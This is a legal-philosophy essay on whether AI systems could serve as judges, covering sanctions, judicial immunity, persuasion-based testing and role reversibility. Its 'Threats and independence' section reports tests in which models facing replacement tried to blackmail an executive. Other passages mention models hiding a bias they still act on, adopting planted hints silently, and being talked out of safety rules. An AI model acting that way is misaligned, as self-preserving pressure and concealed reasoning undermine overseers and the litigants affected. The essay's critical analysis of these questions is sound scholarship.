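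Sparrow's argument applies only partly to courts. He excuses programmers only if they were not negligent, and a court has far more opportunity to be careful than an army in combat. A court can test a system on thousands of old cases and delay an eviction until someone has reviewed the order. When a system still fails badly, the cause will often be a person's carelessness.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that when a machine harms people, they look for a culpable wrongdoer, but that neither an autonomous robot nor its makers will usually be culpable enough. He calls the unmet desire for punishment a retribution gap. The law can fill a gap in compensation by holding a company liable without fault or by paying victims from an insurance fund, but it cannot easily fill a retribution gap this way. Danaher warns that the public may turn on scapegoats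 or lose respect for the law.

Someone who believes in retribution could reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this but thinks the frustrated desire to punish still causes harm. *A night that never grows dark for the lightning* questions the retributive intuitions his account relies on, drawing on work that tries to debunk them.

The responsibility gap should be narrower in adjudication than in war. Nobody thinks that a human judge deserves punishment for an honest mistake about a lease. A judge who takes bribes does deserve it, but if someone paid an engineer to make an AI system favour landlords, both the engineer and the person who paid would deserve punishment.

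### Is the incapacity permanent?

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use the term "sanction incapacity" for the inability of AI systems to be sanctioned. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to find conditions under which accountability is impossible. Some of their sources said that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system because it is not a legal person. Others said that it is a product and cannot bear blame. A third group of statements, found only in the interviews, gave neither reason, as when one engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail".

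Nguyen and colleagues argue that this incapacity follows from a machine's inability to understand or experience consequences. That is true for sanctions that work through understanding or suffering, but a court can withdraw a system from use even if it understands nothing. The interviews are also better evidence of what practitioners believe than of what is impossible. One interviewee pointed out that people bitten by a dog sue its owner, which suggests a similar remedy against the owner of a system. Nguyen and colleagues attribute unaccountability to the whole arrangement of people, systems and institutions, so changing who controls a system and who answers for it may restore accountability.

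In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley goes further and defends punishing machines directly. He imagines future robots with "machine guilt", a mechanism that records a wrong act and its seriousness and then changes how the robot evaluates similar acts. Such a robot could learn from criticism without feeling pain. Cogley concedes that harmless treatment may not strictly count as punishment, but he argues that it could still educate the robot, express condemnation and restore trust, to whatever extent punishing people achieves those aims.

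An LLM does not learn from its own rulings in this way, so someone else would have to notice the wrong and retrain it. Cogley also dismisses retribution too quickly. He treats a wish to hurt the offender for its own sake as sadistic, but a retributivist wants only the suffering the offender deserves. His reply works best for people who value punishment for its effects.

Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven hidden items to win, and the researchers made sure everyone found more. Robovie insisted that each player had found only five. Although hidden operators controlled the robot, 65 per cent of participants held it at least partly accountable, while none held a vending machine accountable.

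The experiment suggests that litigants might blame an AI adjudicator, but it does not suggest that punishing the AI would satisfy them. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that the public will probably want to punish AI, and discusses deletion as a counterpart of the death penalty. Danaher thinks satisfying that wish is dangerous because companies could design machines to attract blame that the companies deserve.

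### Why the law shields human judges

Requiring adjudicators to fear being sued by the people they rule against would disqualify American judges, because judicial immunity protects them from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) shows how far this protection extends. In 1971, an Indiana mother asked Judge Harold Stump to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter, whom she described as "somewhat retarded". He signed the petition the same day without a hearing, and nobody told the girl or appointed anyone to represent her. She went into hospital believing that surgeons would remove her appendix. She learned the truth about two years later, after she had married and failed to become pregnant, and sued Stump and others.

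The Court held, by five votes to three, that Stump was immune. A judge loses immunity only by acting in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction" or by doing something that is not a judicial act. In an example from an 1872 case, a probate judge who tried a criminal case would not be immune, but a criminal judge who convicted someone of a non-existent crime would be. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking whether judges normally perform that function and whether the parties dealt with the judge as a judge. The majority thought approving a petition about a child's affairs met both tests.

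The Court reasoned that judges should act on their convictions "without apprehension of personal consequences". In an earlier case, it had warned that losing parties would otherwise intimidate judges with lawsuits, and said those parties should appeal instead. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, objecting that Stump's secrecy had made an appeal impossible, so the usual justification for immunity did not apply. An AI adjudicator that nobody could sue would raise the same concern if the parties had no practical way to challenge its rulings.

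Arbitrators have similar protection, although its extent varies. American courts generally treat them like judges while they hear and decide a dispute. In England, section 29 of the Arbitration Act 1996 protects arbitrators from liability for what they do in that role unless they act in bad faith. Without some protection, the losing party could try to reopen the dispute by suing the arbitrator.

### A ruling allegedly left to AI

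In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a federal court in Nevada considered whether a judge keeps immunity if she leaves the whole decision to a machine. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, a state judge who had ruled on motions in his family case. He alleged that she had relied wholly on AI. He argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act, and that she had lost jurisdiction by delegating the decision.

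On 12 August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit permanently. She reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, that the dispute concerned a case before Parlade, and that Phillips had cited no authority showing that Parlade lacked jurisdiction. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes that Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether the law would have allowed it. The lawyer Michael Berman writes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (2026) that nothing in the decision supports the allegation.

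The case is a weak test of the issue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada said in its *Order to Show Cause* (2025) that this was at least Phillips's tenth federal suit alleging misconduct related to state courts, and none had succeeded. Still, the result follows naturally from *Stump*, whose test concerns the type of act, not how the judge reached the decision.

The ruling protected a human judge but did not settle whether a company that supplied the AI would also be immune. In 1993, the Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a transcript, partly because reporters do not exercise a judge's discretion. A developer might argue that its system does exercise that discretion. A litigant could reply that the developer was only selling a product and never held the office of judge.

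### What can still happen to a judge, and to a machine

Immunity from damages leaves other ways to deal with a bad judge. An appeal court can reverse the ruling. Disciplinary bodies can reprimand or suspend judges, and some can remove them. Justia Verdict discusses James Brown, an Illinois judge who lost a temporary appointment and sued the state's Supreme Court justices. Immunity probably protects the justices from his claim for damages. Congress can impeach and remove federal judges, but the Senate removed only eight between 1789 and 2010.

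Judges can also go to prison. Mark Ciavarella, a Pennsylvania judge who took money from people connected with private detention centres while sending children there, received a 28-year sentence in 2011. Less serious failures may damage a judge's reputation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that both judges withdrew opinions containing invented citations after an intern and a law clerk had used AI. The chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to both judges.

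A higher court can reverse a machine's ruling just as it can a judge's, without doing anything to the system itself. A tribunal can also suspend a system by withdrawing it, which is faster than a disciplinary body can remove a judge. But withdrawing a system over a fault casts doubt on every case it has decided, so the tribunal would also have to check the system's earlier rulings for that fault.

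An AI adjudicator can be retrained, much as a person can be reformed, or decertified, which means losing official approval to decide cases, as a professional can lose a licence. Both sanctions need safeguards against evasion. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an AI agent could escape a sanction by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as a failed company can reappear under another name. A regulator should therefore track which model a product uses and who controls it. Before approving a successor, it should require the developer to show that the fault is gone.

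Compensation can come from the developer or the body that uses the system. Kardeş and colleagues mention proposals to hold someone liable for harm an AI system causes, as an employer is liable for harm an employee causes. But making a developer pay for every wrong ruling could bring back the pressure that judicial immunity is supposed to prevent.

Suppose the developer pays the same sum each time a party sues over a wrong ruling. Landlords sue after 20 per cent of wrong rulings against them, and tenants after only 2 per cent. If *p* is the probability that the tenant is in the right, the expected cost of each ruling, as a share of that sum, is

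ruling for the tenant: 0.20(1 − *p*)

ruling for the landlord: 0.02*p*

Ruling for the tenant is cheaper only if *p* is above about 0.91. A developer that wanted to save money would therefore make the system demand near certainty from tenants, although the usual civil standard requires only that a claim be more likely than not. It would be safer to make the developer liable for testing inadequately, concealing faults or failing to fix known ones, and to compensate victims of other errors from a public fund.

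### Can a threat move a system with nothing to lose?

A threat works only if its target can foresee the penalty and wants to avoid it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of LLM agents in which sanctions failed to deter. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. An agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Anchor was instructed to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid.

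The experiment does not show that threats can never change an LLM's behaviour, because almost all the sanctions went to one agent with unusual instructions. The paper's narrower conclusion that deterrence may depend on the goals an agent is given seems right. An operator could tell an AI judge to avoid penalties, but could also tell it directly not to favour famous landlords.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests another way to create a stake: letting AI systems own property they could lose. This might suit an AI trader, but it would be awkward in a judge. Courts try to ensure that judges have no financial interest in their cases, and a system that could lose money because of a ruling would have one.

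Training can prevent some misconduct without the threat of sanctions. A corrupt judge may refuse a bribe because she foresees prison. Training is more like reforming the judge than deterring her, because it changes how a model tends to respond whether or not the model foresees a penalty. If an AI system favours famous landlords, its developer can train it on pairs of cases that differ only in the landlord's name, then check whether the preference has disappeared on new pairs.

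Fear of exposure may restrain a judge even in a situation no one anticipated, but developers can use training to correct only the faults they have found or foreseen. They may also teach a model to stop mentioning a bias it still acts on.

Deterrence still matters because developers need a reason to look for faults. Companies and their managers can foresee losing a contract and want to avoid it. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the penalty does. If developers respond similarly, frequent independent tests would do more good than rare but very large fines.

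### Threats and independence

Even if engineers could build a system that feared sanctions, a court might not want it. The fear that discourages a judge from taking bribes could also discourage her from ruling against a powerful government. Human institutions try to keep only the first effect by punishing corruption while protecting judges from retaliation for unpopular decisions.

An AI system that cared about its own survival would be hard to protect in this way. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models learned from a fictional company's emails that they were about to be replaced, and some tried to blackmail the executive responsible. An adjudicator with a similar motive would have reason to please whoever could switch it off, or to hide its errors from them. A system with no stake in whether it stayed in office would be safer.

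A court can still lack independence, however, even if its AI judge is indifferent to sanction. A minister who disliked a series of rulings could order a new version, or a developer could change the model to keep a government contract. Replacing a model might take an afternoon, whereas removing a federal judge requires a vote in both houses of Congress. The power to withdraw or retrain a system should therefore belong to a body independent of the parties. That body should act only on failed tests or proven faults, not because a government has lost too many cases.

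### A sanctionable decider or a sanctionable someone?

Sanctions can remove a bad decider or deter bad decisions, and neither purpose requires the machine itself to have interests or a conscience. Removal requires only that someone can withdraw the system. Deterrence requires people who can foresee penalties and who control how the system is built and used.

Assurance also depends mainly on people. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. In a court, that person might be the chief judge, who would resign if the system failed badly.

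Danaher's discussion of military command shows the risk of holding a chief judge responsible for a system's errors. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. Imprisoning a chief judge for an error that nobody could have prevented would be similarly unjust. Resignation is easier to defend because it need not imply guilt, and the judge would have accepted the risk with the post. But if the judge had no power to stop the system, the arrangement would still be a sham, which Nguyen and colleagues call "nominal responsibility".

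Some parties may want a different assurance, that whoever judges them could one day stand trial too. A supervisor's resignation would not provide that, but this demand concerns who may judge others, and it would not be met even if every sanction worked.

Condemnation only partly depends on having a decider that can be sanctioned. An appeal court can publicly declare that a ruling was unjust, and the victim and the public can understand this even if the machine cannot. But if the aim is to make the decider recognise the wrong and repent, it must be able to understand blame.

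Desert is the one purpose of sanctions that always requires a culpable wrongdoer. A person who corrupted an AI adjudicator or ignored a known fault in it can deserve punishment. If the AI did something comparable to Ciavarella's crimes and no human was at fault, its victims could receive a reversal and compensation, but there would be nobody to punish. A legislature that considers such punishment essential has a reason to keep human judges, however well AI decides cases.

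## Is it enough that the system decides well?

A litigant who receives a correct ruling may not care whether the adjudicator had stable commitments or could answer for its reasons. On one view she is right, and requiring a list of capacities is excessive, because courts exist to produce good decisions. On another view the requirements are insufficient, because a machine could have every ability an examiner can test and still be unfit to judge a person.

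### Judging the product

The American law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that deciding well is enough. If a program diagnoses illnesses reliably, he says, patients should use it whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Likewise, if a system writes sound opinions, a court should accept it as a judge without asking how it arrived at them.

He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The system and, say, ten human judges decide the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, then reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The system passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. It doesn't have to beat the best one, since the railway could never have hired a whole team of workers as good as John Henry. A system meant for a supreme court would compete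 with experienced appeal judges.

The panel scores each opinion by whether it persuades them, which means that they come to agree with the result and don't merely admire the argument. Volokh prefers this standard to correctness because experts disagree about what is correct, and one expert often finds several answers defensible. The standard also suggests a design for the judge. Let *R* be the set of possible results, *M*(*r*) the most persuasive opinion the system can write for result *r*, and *P*(*o*) how persuasive the panel would find opinion *o*. The system then chooses

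the *r* in *R* for which *P*(*M*(*r*)) is highest

and issues that opinion. A program that can write good briefs for both sides therefore needs only one more ability to become a judge, which is to tell which of its own briefs is better.

In a separate test for findings of fact, the contestants watch recorded testimony from cases where the examiner knows the truth, for example because decisive evidence came to light later.

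Volokh would promote a system in stages, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner once nobody needs to correct her drafts. The system would start by drafting opinions for judges to review. It could decide arbitrations before it decides court cases, because the parties to an arbitration can consent to it. A consumer group and a business group might agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results, and endorse the AI arbitrator if its awards satisfied both groups.

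Volokh illustrates his indifference to process with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal is programmed with the rules of law. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If Robby's opinions persuaded the panel more often than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby. Someone who requires functional capacities can agree, because Robby responds to reasons as long as its rulings change when the relevant facts do. But a panel probably can't tell whether they do by reading finished opinions.

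### What a panel of readers can miss

A legal expert found nothing unsound in the conflicting answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models gave to the same appeals, so a panel that saw only one answer might well have agreed with it. Volokh's design increases this risk because the system searches for the most persuasive opinion. Suppose a tenant should win because of a dull cross-reference between two schedules of a statute, while the landlord's case is a simple story about a broken promise. If the system scores the landlord's opinion higher, it rules for him and leaves out the cross-reference, and the panel agrees and counts the error as a success.

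Volokh answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates, and that opinions they accept are all anyone can reasonably ask for. But a judge at a hearing has an opposing lawyer to point out the cross-reference. The panel would need a substitute, such as the full case file and the best opinion for the other side. Without the file, the panel could not notice an invented fact, such as the previous convictions that LexGuard's copies of GPT-5.2 added to a drug case.

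Readers also cannot see why the system decided as it did. Volokh accepts that an AI judge's stated reasons may not be why it reached the result, and asks only that they support it. To detect prejudice, he separately proposes changing a witness's race or sex and seeing whether the decision changes. This is a good test, but it measures how the system would have decided a different case, so by adding it he already requires part of reasons-responsiveness.

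In hard cases, the panel's votes depend partly on who sits on it. Retired judges might agree more often than Suttle and Lillis's two law graduates did, but they also differ over how to read statutes. Volokh expects developers to offer competing AI judges for different legal philosophies, and he would let elected politicians serve as the panel for the highest courts. To protect the law from short-lived shifts in opinion, panel members could serve staggered 18-year terms and choose a new AI judge every three years. This is no more political than the way many countries appoint human judges. But winning the panel's vote shows that the panel likes a system's opinions, which is weaker than showing that the system decides well.

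New law is a harder problem. Law firms promote associates on their record, but a good record on familiar cases is weaker evidence that a machine will handle new law well, as GPT-4.1's one-sided success in the car accident experiment showed.

When judges develop the law, they also have to predict how people will respond to a new rule. Volokh concedes that the evaluators predict poorly themselves, so a system could win the contest by sharing their mistakes. He would use the contest anyway, because he knows of no better measure and human judges are also bad at prediction. He may be right about predicting a rule's social effects. But to test whether a system will apply an unfamiliar statute, an examiner can do better by inventing one and checking whether the system's rulings follow it.

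Deciding well therefore has to include deciding future cases well, and reasons-responsiveness and stable commitments make good results likely to continue. Volokh has a better argument against requiring a system to give its real reasons. If every ruling were right, the parties would lose little by not knowing what produced it. But nobody will ever know that every ruling is right, and a party who suspects hers is wrong needs the real reasons to show it.

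### A perfect predictor

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), the legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks no court should use an AI judge, though he grants that its opinions might be word for word what a good human judge would write.

He imagines two creatures. The Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, lives in a deterministic universe, knows where every particle is and can calculate which ink marks a human judge would leave on the page. The syntax monster lives in a universe where earlier texts determine later ones, and it predicts the judge's opinion from patterns in old documents. People in each universe appoint the creature as a judge, and it orders a man called Tom to pay Chris ten shillings.

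If Tom asks why he ought to pay, the Martian's truthful answer would be about the arrangement of particles, and the monster's would be about how often certain strings of characters occur. Neither answers his question, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave. He could do the same if a human judge's only explanation were that she had missed lunch.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

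1. In any legal system worth having, a decision must rest on a rationale that at least attempts to justify it, such as a rule or a precedent.
2. A cause or a correlation is not such a rationale, even if relying on it gives the right result every time.
3. AI systems decide only by correlation, perhaps with some causal inference, and better technology will not change this.
4. An AI judge's decisions therefore lack a rationale, however accurate they are.

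He thinks the written opinion does not help, because it had nothing to do with how the system decided, and a bystander could have supplied one just as well. He adds that in many cases several outcomes are defensible, and the one a court chooses becomes the right one partly because the court reached it by a defensible process. He would therefore let the monster replace an economist who forecasts markets, since a forecast needs no justification, but not a judge.

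The first premise is plausible. If a court tossed a coin in every close case and paid an excellent writer to justify the result, the losing parties would have a fair complaint, even if each opinion could persuade a panel. But the standard is lower than it seems. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that a judge who applies rules mechanically meets it, and he accepts in a footnote that even a tyrant's whim does, since a whim is an answer to Tom's question, although usually a bad one. A standard that a tyrant meets and a perfectly accurate machine fails identifies one possible defect in a decision, but it can't be a general measure of who should judge.

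Some machines should also be able to meet such a low standard. In England's Online Civil Money Claims service, an algorithm sets the instalments when a defendant admits a debt and asks for time to pay (Meliniotis 2026, *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*). If the algorithm applies a fixed formula, "because the rule says so" is a true account of its decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says his argument also holds against automated payment orders, but a clerk who applied the same formula by hand would meet the standard. LexGuard raises a similar difficulty, because its solver applies the conditions of a statute and Ebrahimi Afrouzi requires only that some normative element be present.

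### Do present models only correlate?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi defends the third premise, a claim about technology, by arguing that all AI of the relevant kind makes predictions. A system that flags hate speech predicts which posts a human moderator would flag. He cites research in which systems did this better after training on people's judgments about whether a post broke a rule than on their judgments about whether it contained hate speech. This is because people find a violation less readily than they see the forbidden feature. The improved systems still made predictions, and he thinks an AI judge would likewise predict which outcome people would regard as correct.

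This describes the first stage of training an LLM, when it learns to predict the next token, but it fits later stages less well. In the usual sequence, as described by Sarma (2026) in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, which also argues against treating LLMs as agents, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings as a single score, and the developer adjusts the LLM to earn higher scores. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that the score is itself a prediction of human approval. But developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that runs, where the model earns its reward without predicting anyone's opinion.

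What a system does now can also differ from how it learned to do it. A child might start by trying to guess the answers at the back of an arithmetic book, but once she has learned to add, she gets her answers by adding. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List defends a similar possibility for machines. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a system trained only to predict text might form something like beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had internal representations of places and dates that held up when the wording of the prompt changed.

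If a model can represent where a city is, it may be able to represent a legal rule. List's account of causal control provides a way to test whether the rule affects the model's rulings. In his example, his intention to vote yes in a committee causes his arm to go up if he would not raise it without the intention, and would still raise it with the intention in other similar circumstances. For a legal rule, the first condition is that the ruling changes when the rule does, and the second is that the ruling stays the same when only irrelevant details change. These conditions are close to the change alignment and invariance that Chen and colleagues set out to measure.

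GPT-5 met both conditions in the car accident experiment, where its rulings changed with the governing rule but not with sympathy. The rule explains those rulings better than word frequencies would. GPT-4.1 failed the first condition.

The evidence counts against the third premise as a claim about every possible system, although one simple dispute does not show that GPT-5 follows rules in general, and newer models still adopt planted hints without mentioning them. The premise may still be true of a particular model in a particular kind of case, and a tribunal could find out whether it is. Ebrahimi Afrouzi might object that GPT-5 merely correlated its answers with the rule, but if "correlation" covers every reliable response to a rule, a law student who learned the subject from past cases also decides by correlation.

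### Sampling and scores

Two papers from 2026 argue that the way language models work rules out acting for reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that only an agent that takes on commitments can be morally responsible, and that such an agent needs mental states that mean something to it and the ability to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. Keshet puts LLMs in the same class as the thermometer, and adds that drawing tokens at random is not choosing, because chance does not give anyone authorship of an action.

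Keshet is right about chance, but the point settles little. If anything in a model resembles choosing, it is the computation that assigns probabilities to words, which happens before any random draw. Suppose a model has processed a file and gives the word "dismissed" a probability of 99.9 per cent. The draw then hardly matters, and at a temperature of zero there is no draw.

Keshet argues that this computation is merely statistical, partly because training rewards likely text rather than true text. By that reasoning, people would have no beliefs either, since evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, not truth as such. Keshet also observes that a model may generate a claim that people ought to keep promises and elsewhere a defense of breaking them, and claims that it lacks the capacity to reconcile the two. An examiner can test this by showing a model both statements and checking how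 it handles later cases.

Examiners cannot test one part of the argument, the claim that an LLM's states mean nothing to the LLM itself. From this claim, Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, users and institutions, and that models may assist human decisions but should not count as bearers of moral judgment. Someone could accept the first conclusion and still ask whether a council that takes responsibility for parking appeals may let a tested system decide them.

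Sarma argues that an agent governed by norms must treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and stop when one is threatened. Sarma compares how an autopilot and a human pilot respond when their instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot keeps calculating, while the pilot recognises that carrying on as before is impermissible. According to Sarma, an LLM can only be like the autopilot, because its training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one score. If accuracy earns 100 points, the system will sacrifice it whenever doing so earns 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma regards this as a formal limit of all systems built on optimisation.

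The worry matters for courts, where a judge must hear the defendant however much time a shortcut would save. But the arithmetic does not prove that a trained system will always have its price. Let *v* be 1 if a system breaks a rule and 0 if it keeps to it, and let *s* be the value of everything else, which can range from 0 to 50. Suppose the score is

*U* = *s* − 100*v*

Breaking the rule then scores at most −50 and keeping to it scores at least 0, so a system that maximised *U* would never break it. Sarma's trade can happen only if the other benefits can outweigh the penalty. In an LLM, the score shapes the weights during training and is not calculated when the model decides a case. Training may leave the model with a firm rule or only a loose tendency.

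Sarma would reply that a limit which holds because it scores well is not a norm, even if it never gives way. That may be right, but Sarma also holds that outside observation can show that the required capacity is absent but never that it is present, even in people. If so, no candidate, human or machine, could prove that it had the capacity. A tribunal can still learn from failures, and Sarma lists real cases in which users talk models out of their safety rules and models agree with false statements to please people. These failures are good reasons to distrust a model's limits until an examiner has tried hard to break them.

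### What anyone can observe in another judge

Legal realists object that critics of AI judges hold human judges to an imaginary standard. Volokh writes that people often do not know why they reached a judgment, especially about whether to believe a witness. The networks in their brains produce a reaction, and then they write an explanation that they hope will persuade.

The first of Ebrahimi Afrouzi's two replies is that if human judges also lacked a rationale, this would discredit human courts without supporting AI ones. But the realist is comparing the two, and since courts accept decisions that mix legal reasons with other influences, they need a further reason to reject a machine whose mixture is no worse. Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that juries make this comparison awkward for him, because a jury gives no reasons and its members may have voted the same way for different reasons. He suggests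 that findings of fact may not need a normative rationale, or that each juror's private reasons may be enough, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

His second reply is that the realist confuses levels. Neurons correspond to the circuits in a computer, whereas a judge's reasoning takes place at a higher level, and he thinks it does not reduce to neurons. But if neurons, none of which understands law, can together produce legal reasoning, simple computations might too. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says algorithms do reduce to their circuits, but List points out that software engineers cannot do their work without describing what a program does at a higher level. List also thinks that explaining some AI systems may require attributing beliefs and goals to them.

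List extends this to free will. In his view, a system has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and goals. Criminal courts use the same idea when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. If these terms explain a system's behavior well, he takes that as evidence that the system really is an agent, much as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He does not claim that any current system qualifies. If he is right, Keshet cannot rule out that machines make choices just by describing how they work, although free will alone does not qualify anyone to judge.

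Functionalists ask why a machine should have to prove more than a person does, since people only infer each other's understanding from what they say and do. Keshet answers that a system with the right outputs may still have states that mean nothing to it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says his view is compatible with functionalism, because AI and human judges differ functionally in that only the human decides on reasons. His disagreement with functionalists is therefore largely factual and concerns whether an AI judge decides on reasons.

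The functionalist is right that tests of ability are the only public evidence available, but the same words are weaker evidence of reasoning when they come from an LLM than when they come from a person. We assume that other people reason, in part because their brains are like ours and they learned to speak by living in the same world. An LLM learned from the writing of people who had reasons, so it would talk about reasons whether or not it had any.

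Meliniotis, who writes about construction disputes in English law, answers both groups without claiming that human judges are wiser or more candid. He argues that a binding decision needs a responsible human author who can own it as their judgment. He considers reasons less essential, since English law lets parties agree to an arbitrator's award without them. He adds that judges must disclose conflicts and can be challenged, whereas nobody can meaningfully inspect a model's bias. His claim about models goes too far, since Hu and colleagues did inspect a model's bias.

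People can also worry about AI judges without believing that there is something special about human reasoning. In *Deconstructing the Dichotomy*, Aytekin criticises a strict division between human and computational reasoning but agrees that AI threatens the part of law that consists of people deliberating and participating.

### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others should be liable to be judged themselves, a condition they call role reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of dangerous driving, for example, is subject to the same traffic law. They say that the possibility of being judged gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. Their main example is the criminal jury. They add that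 the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role reversibility makes mercy easier. They also argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. They would keep some decisions for people even if machines became better by every utilitarian measure.

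Volokh argues that a court's judgments should be merciful but that the judge need not be. If a panel thought a machine's sentences wiser and more compassionate than a person's, he would prefer the machine. This is a good answer for a defendant who mainly wants a shorter sentence, but it does not address the idea that mercy comes from someone who could have been the defendant and chooses to be lenient. The two articles are also hard to reconcile. If robot defendants would make robot judges acceptable, a machine could in principle satisfy role reversibility, and it is unclear why it could then never show mercy.

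Taken strictly, the ideal would also disqualify many human judges. An immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported. An adult who sits as a judge in a youth court is too old to be a defendant there. The judges who tried Momčilo Perišić had no prospect of being charged over a war they took no part in. In commercial courts, many of the parties are companies, and a judge cannot become a company.

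A looser version requires only that judges live under the law in general. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the condition as being eligible to be subject to the laws one applies. Most human judges meet this condition, but it weakens the connection between the judge's position and the case. For example, a harsh eviction rule poses little more risk to a wealthy judge who will never rent a home again than to a machine.

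Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the argument from role reversibility even though he opposes AI judges. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) contends that role reversibility serves further ends, which courts with AI judges might achieve by other means. One end could be restraint, since people who live under a rule have a motive not to make it cruel. A tribunal might get the same restraint by letting tenants and landlords help write the system's instructions. But if the point is that citizens should judge one another, a court with an AI judge cannot achieve it by other means.

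### Two kinds of doctor

Volokh's first example is a program that diagnoses patients well. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas also uses medicine, but to make a different point. His paper *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* that contrasts two kinds of doctor, who might both prescribe the same medicine. One treats slaves and gives orders without explanation. The other treats free people, learns from them about their illness and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded them.

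Tasioulas (2023) argues that the debate about AI judges has concentrated on outputs, such as whether decisions conform to the law, and neglected the value of the process, including explainability, answerability and reciprocity. A machine could ask a tenant what happened, send her a draft ruling and change it if she refuted its reasons. Reciprocity is harder. A machine can take part if reciprocity means only that each side can question the other and respond. But if it means that two people recognise each other as equals under a shared law, conversational skill is not enough.

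Tasioulas says that these values do not by themselves rule out replacing judges with AI in every context, although they reveal drawbacks that a comparison of outputs would miss. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* (2024), Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, reports a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI cannot and should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now. Only the objection that AI cannot replace them would weaken as the systems improved.

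### Evidence and respect

A system that passed every test an examiner could devise would apply invented statutes correctly, ignore sympathy and fame, and keep to its limits even when breaking them would save money or please a minister. With such a system, the worry about persuasive but mistaken opinions would largely disappear, and Sarma's prediction that trained limits eventually give way would look doubtful. If researchers could also show that the legal rule itself, rather than a stand-in for it, drove the decisions, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's third premise would be hard to maintain. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that current tools for reading a model's internal activity cannot show this reliably.

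The same record would not make the roles reversible, because the system still could not be evicted or imprisoned. The record also would not show that the system's states meant anything to it, or that the system and the tenant were equals under the law. People who think a litigant is owed these things are making a claim about respect, which further testing would not address.

Surveys cannot settle that claim either. Meliniotis cites work by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they believe the decision-maker listened and took them seriously. This is useful to anyone designing a tribunal, but people can be wrong about whether they were taken seriously. A tenant might feel heard by a polite machine although nothing she said could have changed its ruling, or feel ignored by a gruff judge who weighed every word.

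Respect for litigants can also be a reason to use AI. A tenant who waits a year for a human judge while damp spreads through her flat may reasonably feel that the court does not take her seriously. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that backlogs result from underfunding, which is a political choice, so nobody has to choose between delay and AI. But only the government can hire more judges, so until it does, the tenant may still face that choice.

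Suppose she and her landlord both choose a well-tested system, knowing what it is. Meliniotis denies that a contract alone can turn a machine's output into something the state should enforce. But rejecting their choice for the sake of their dignity would override their own view of what dignity requires. Their choice counts for less if the landlord required the system in the lease and she had nowhere else to live. A criminal defendant usually does not choose the judge, and the court condemns him in the name of the public. He has the strongest claim to be judged by a person, even if no one finds any fault in the machine.

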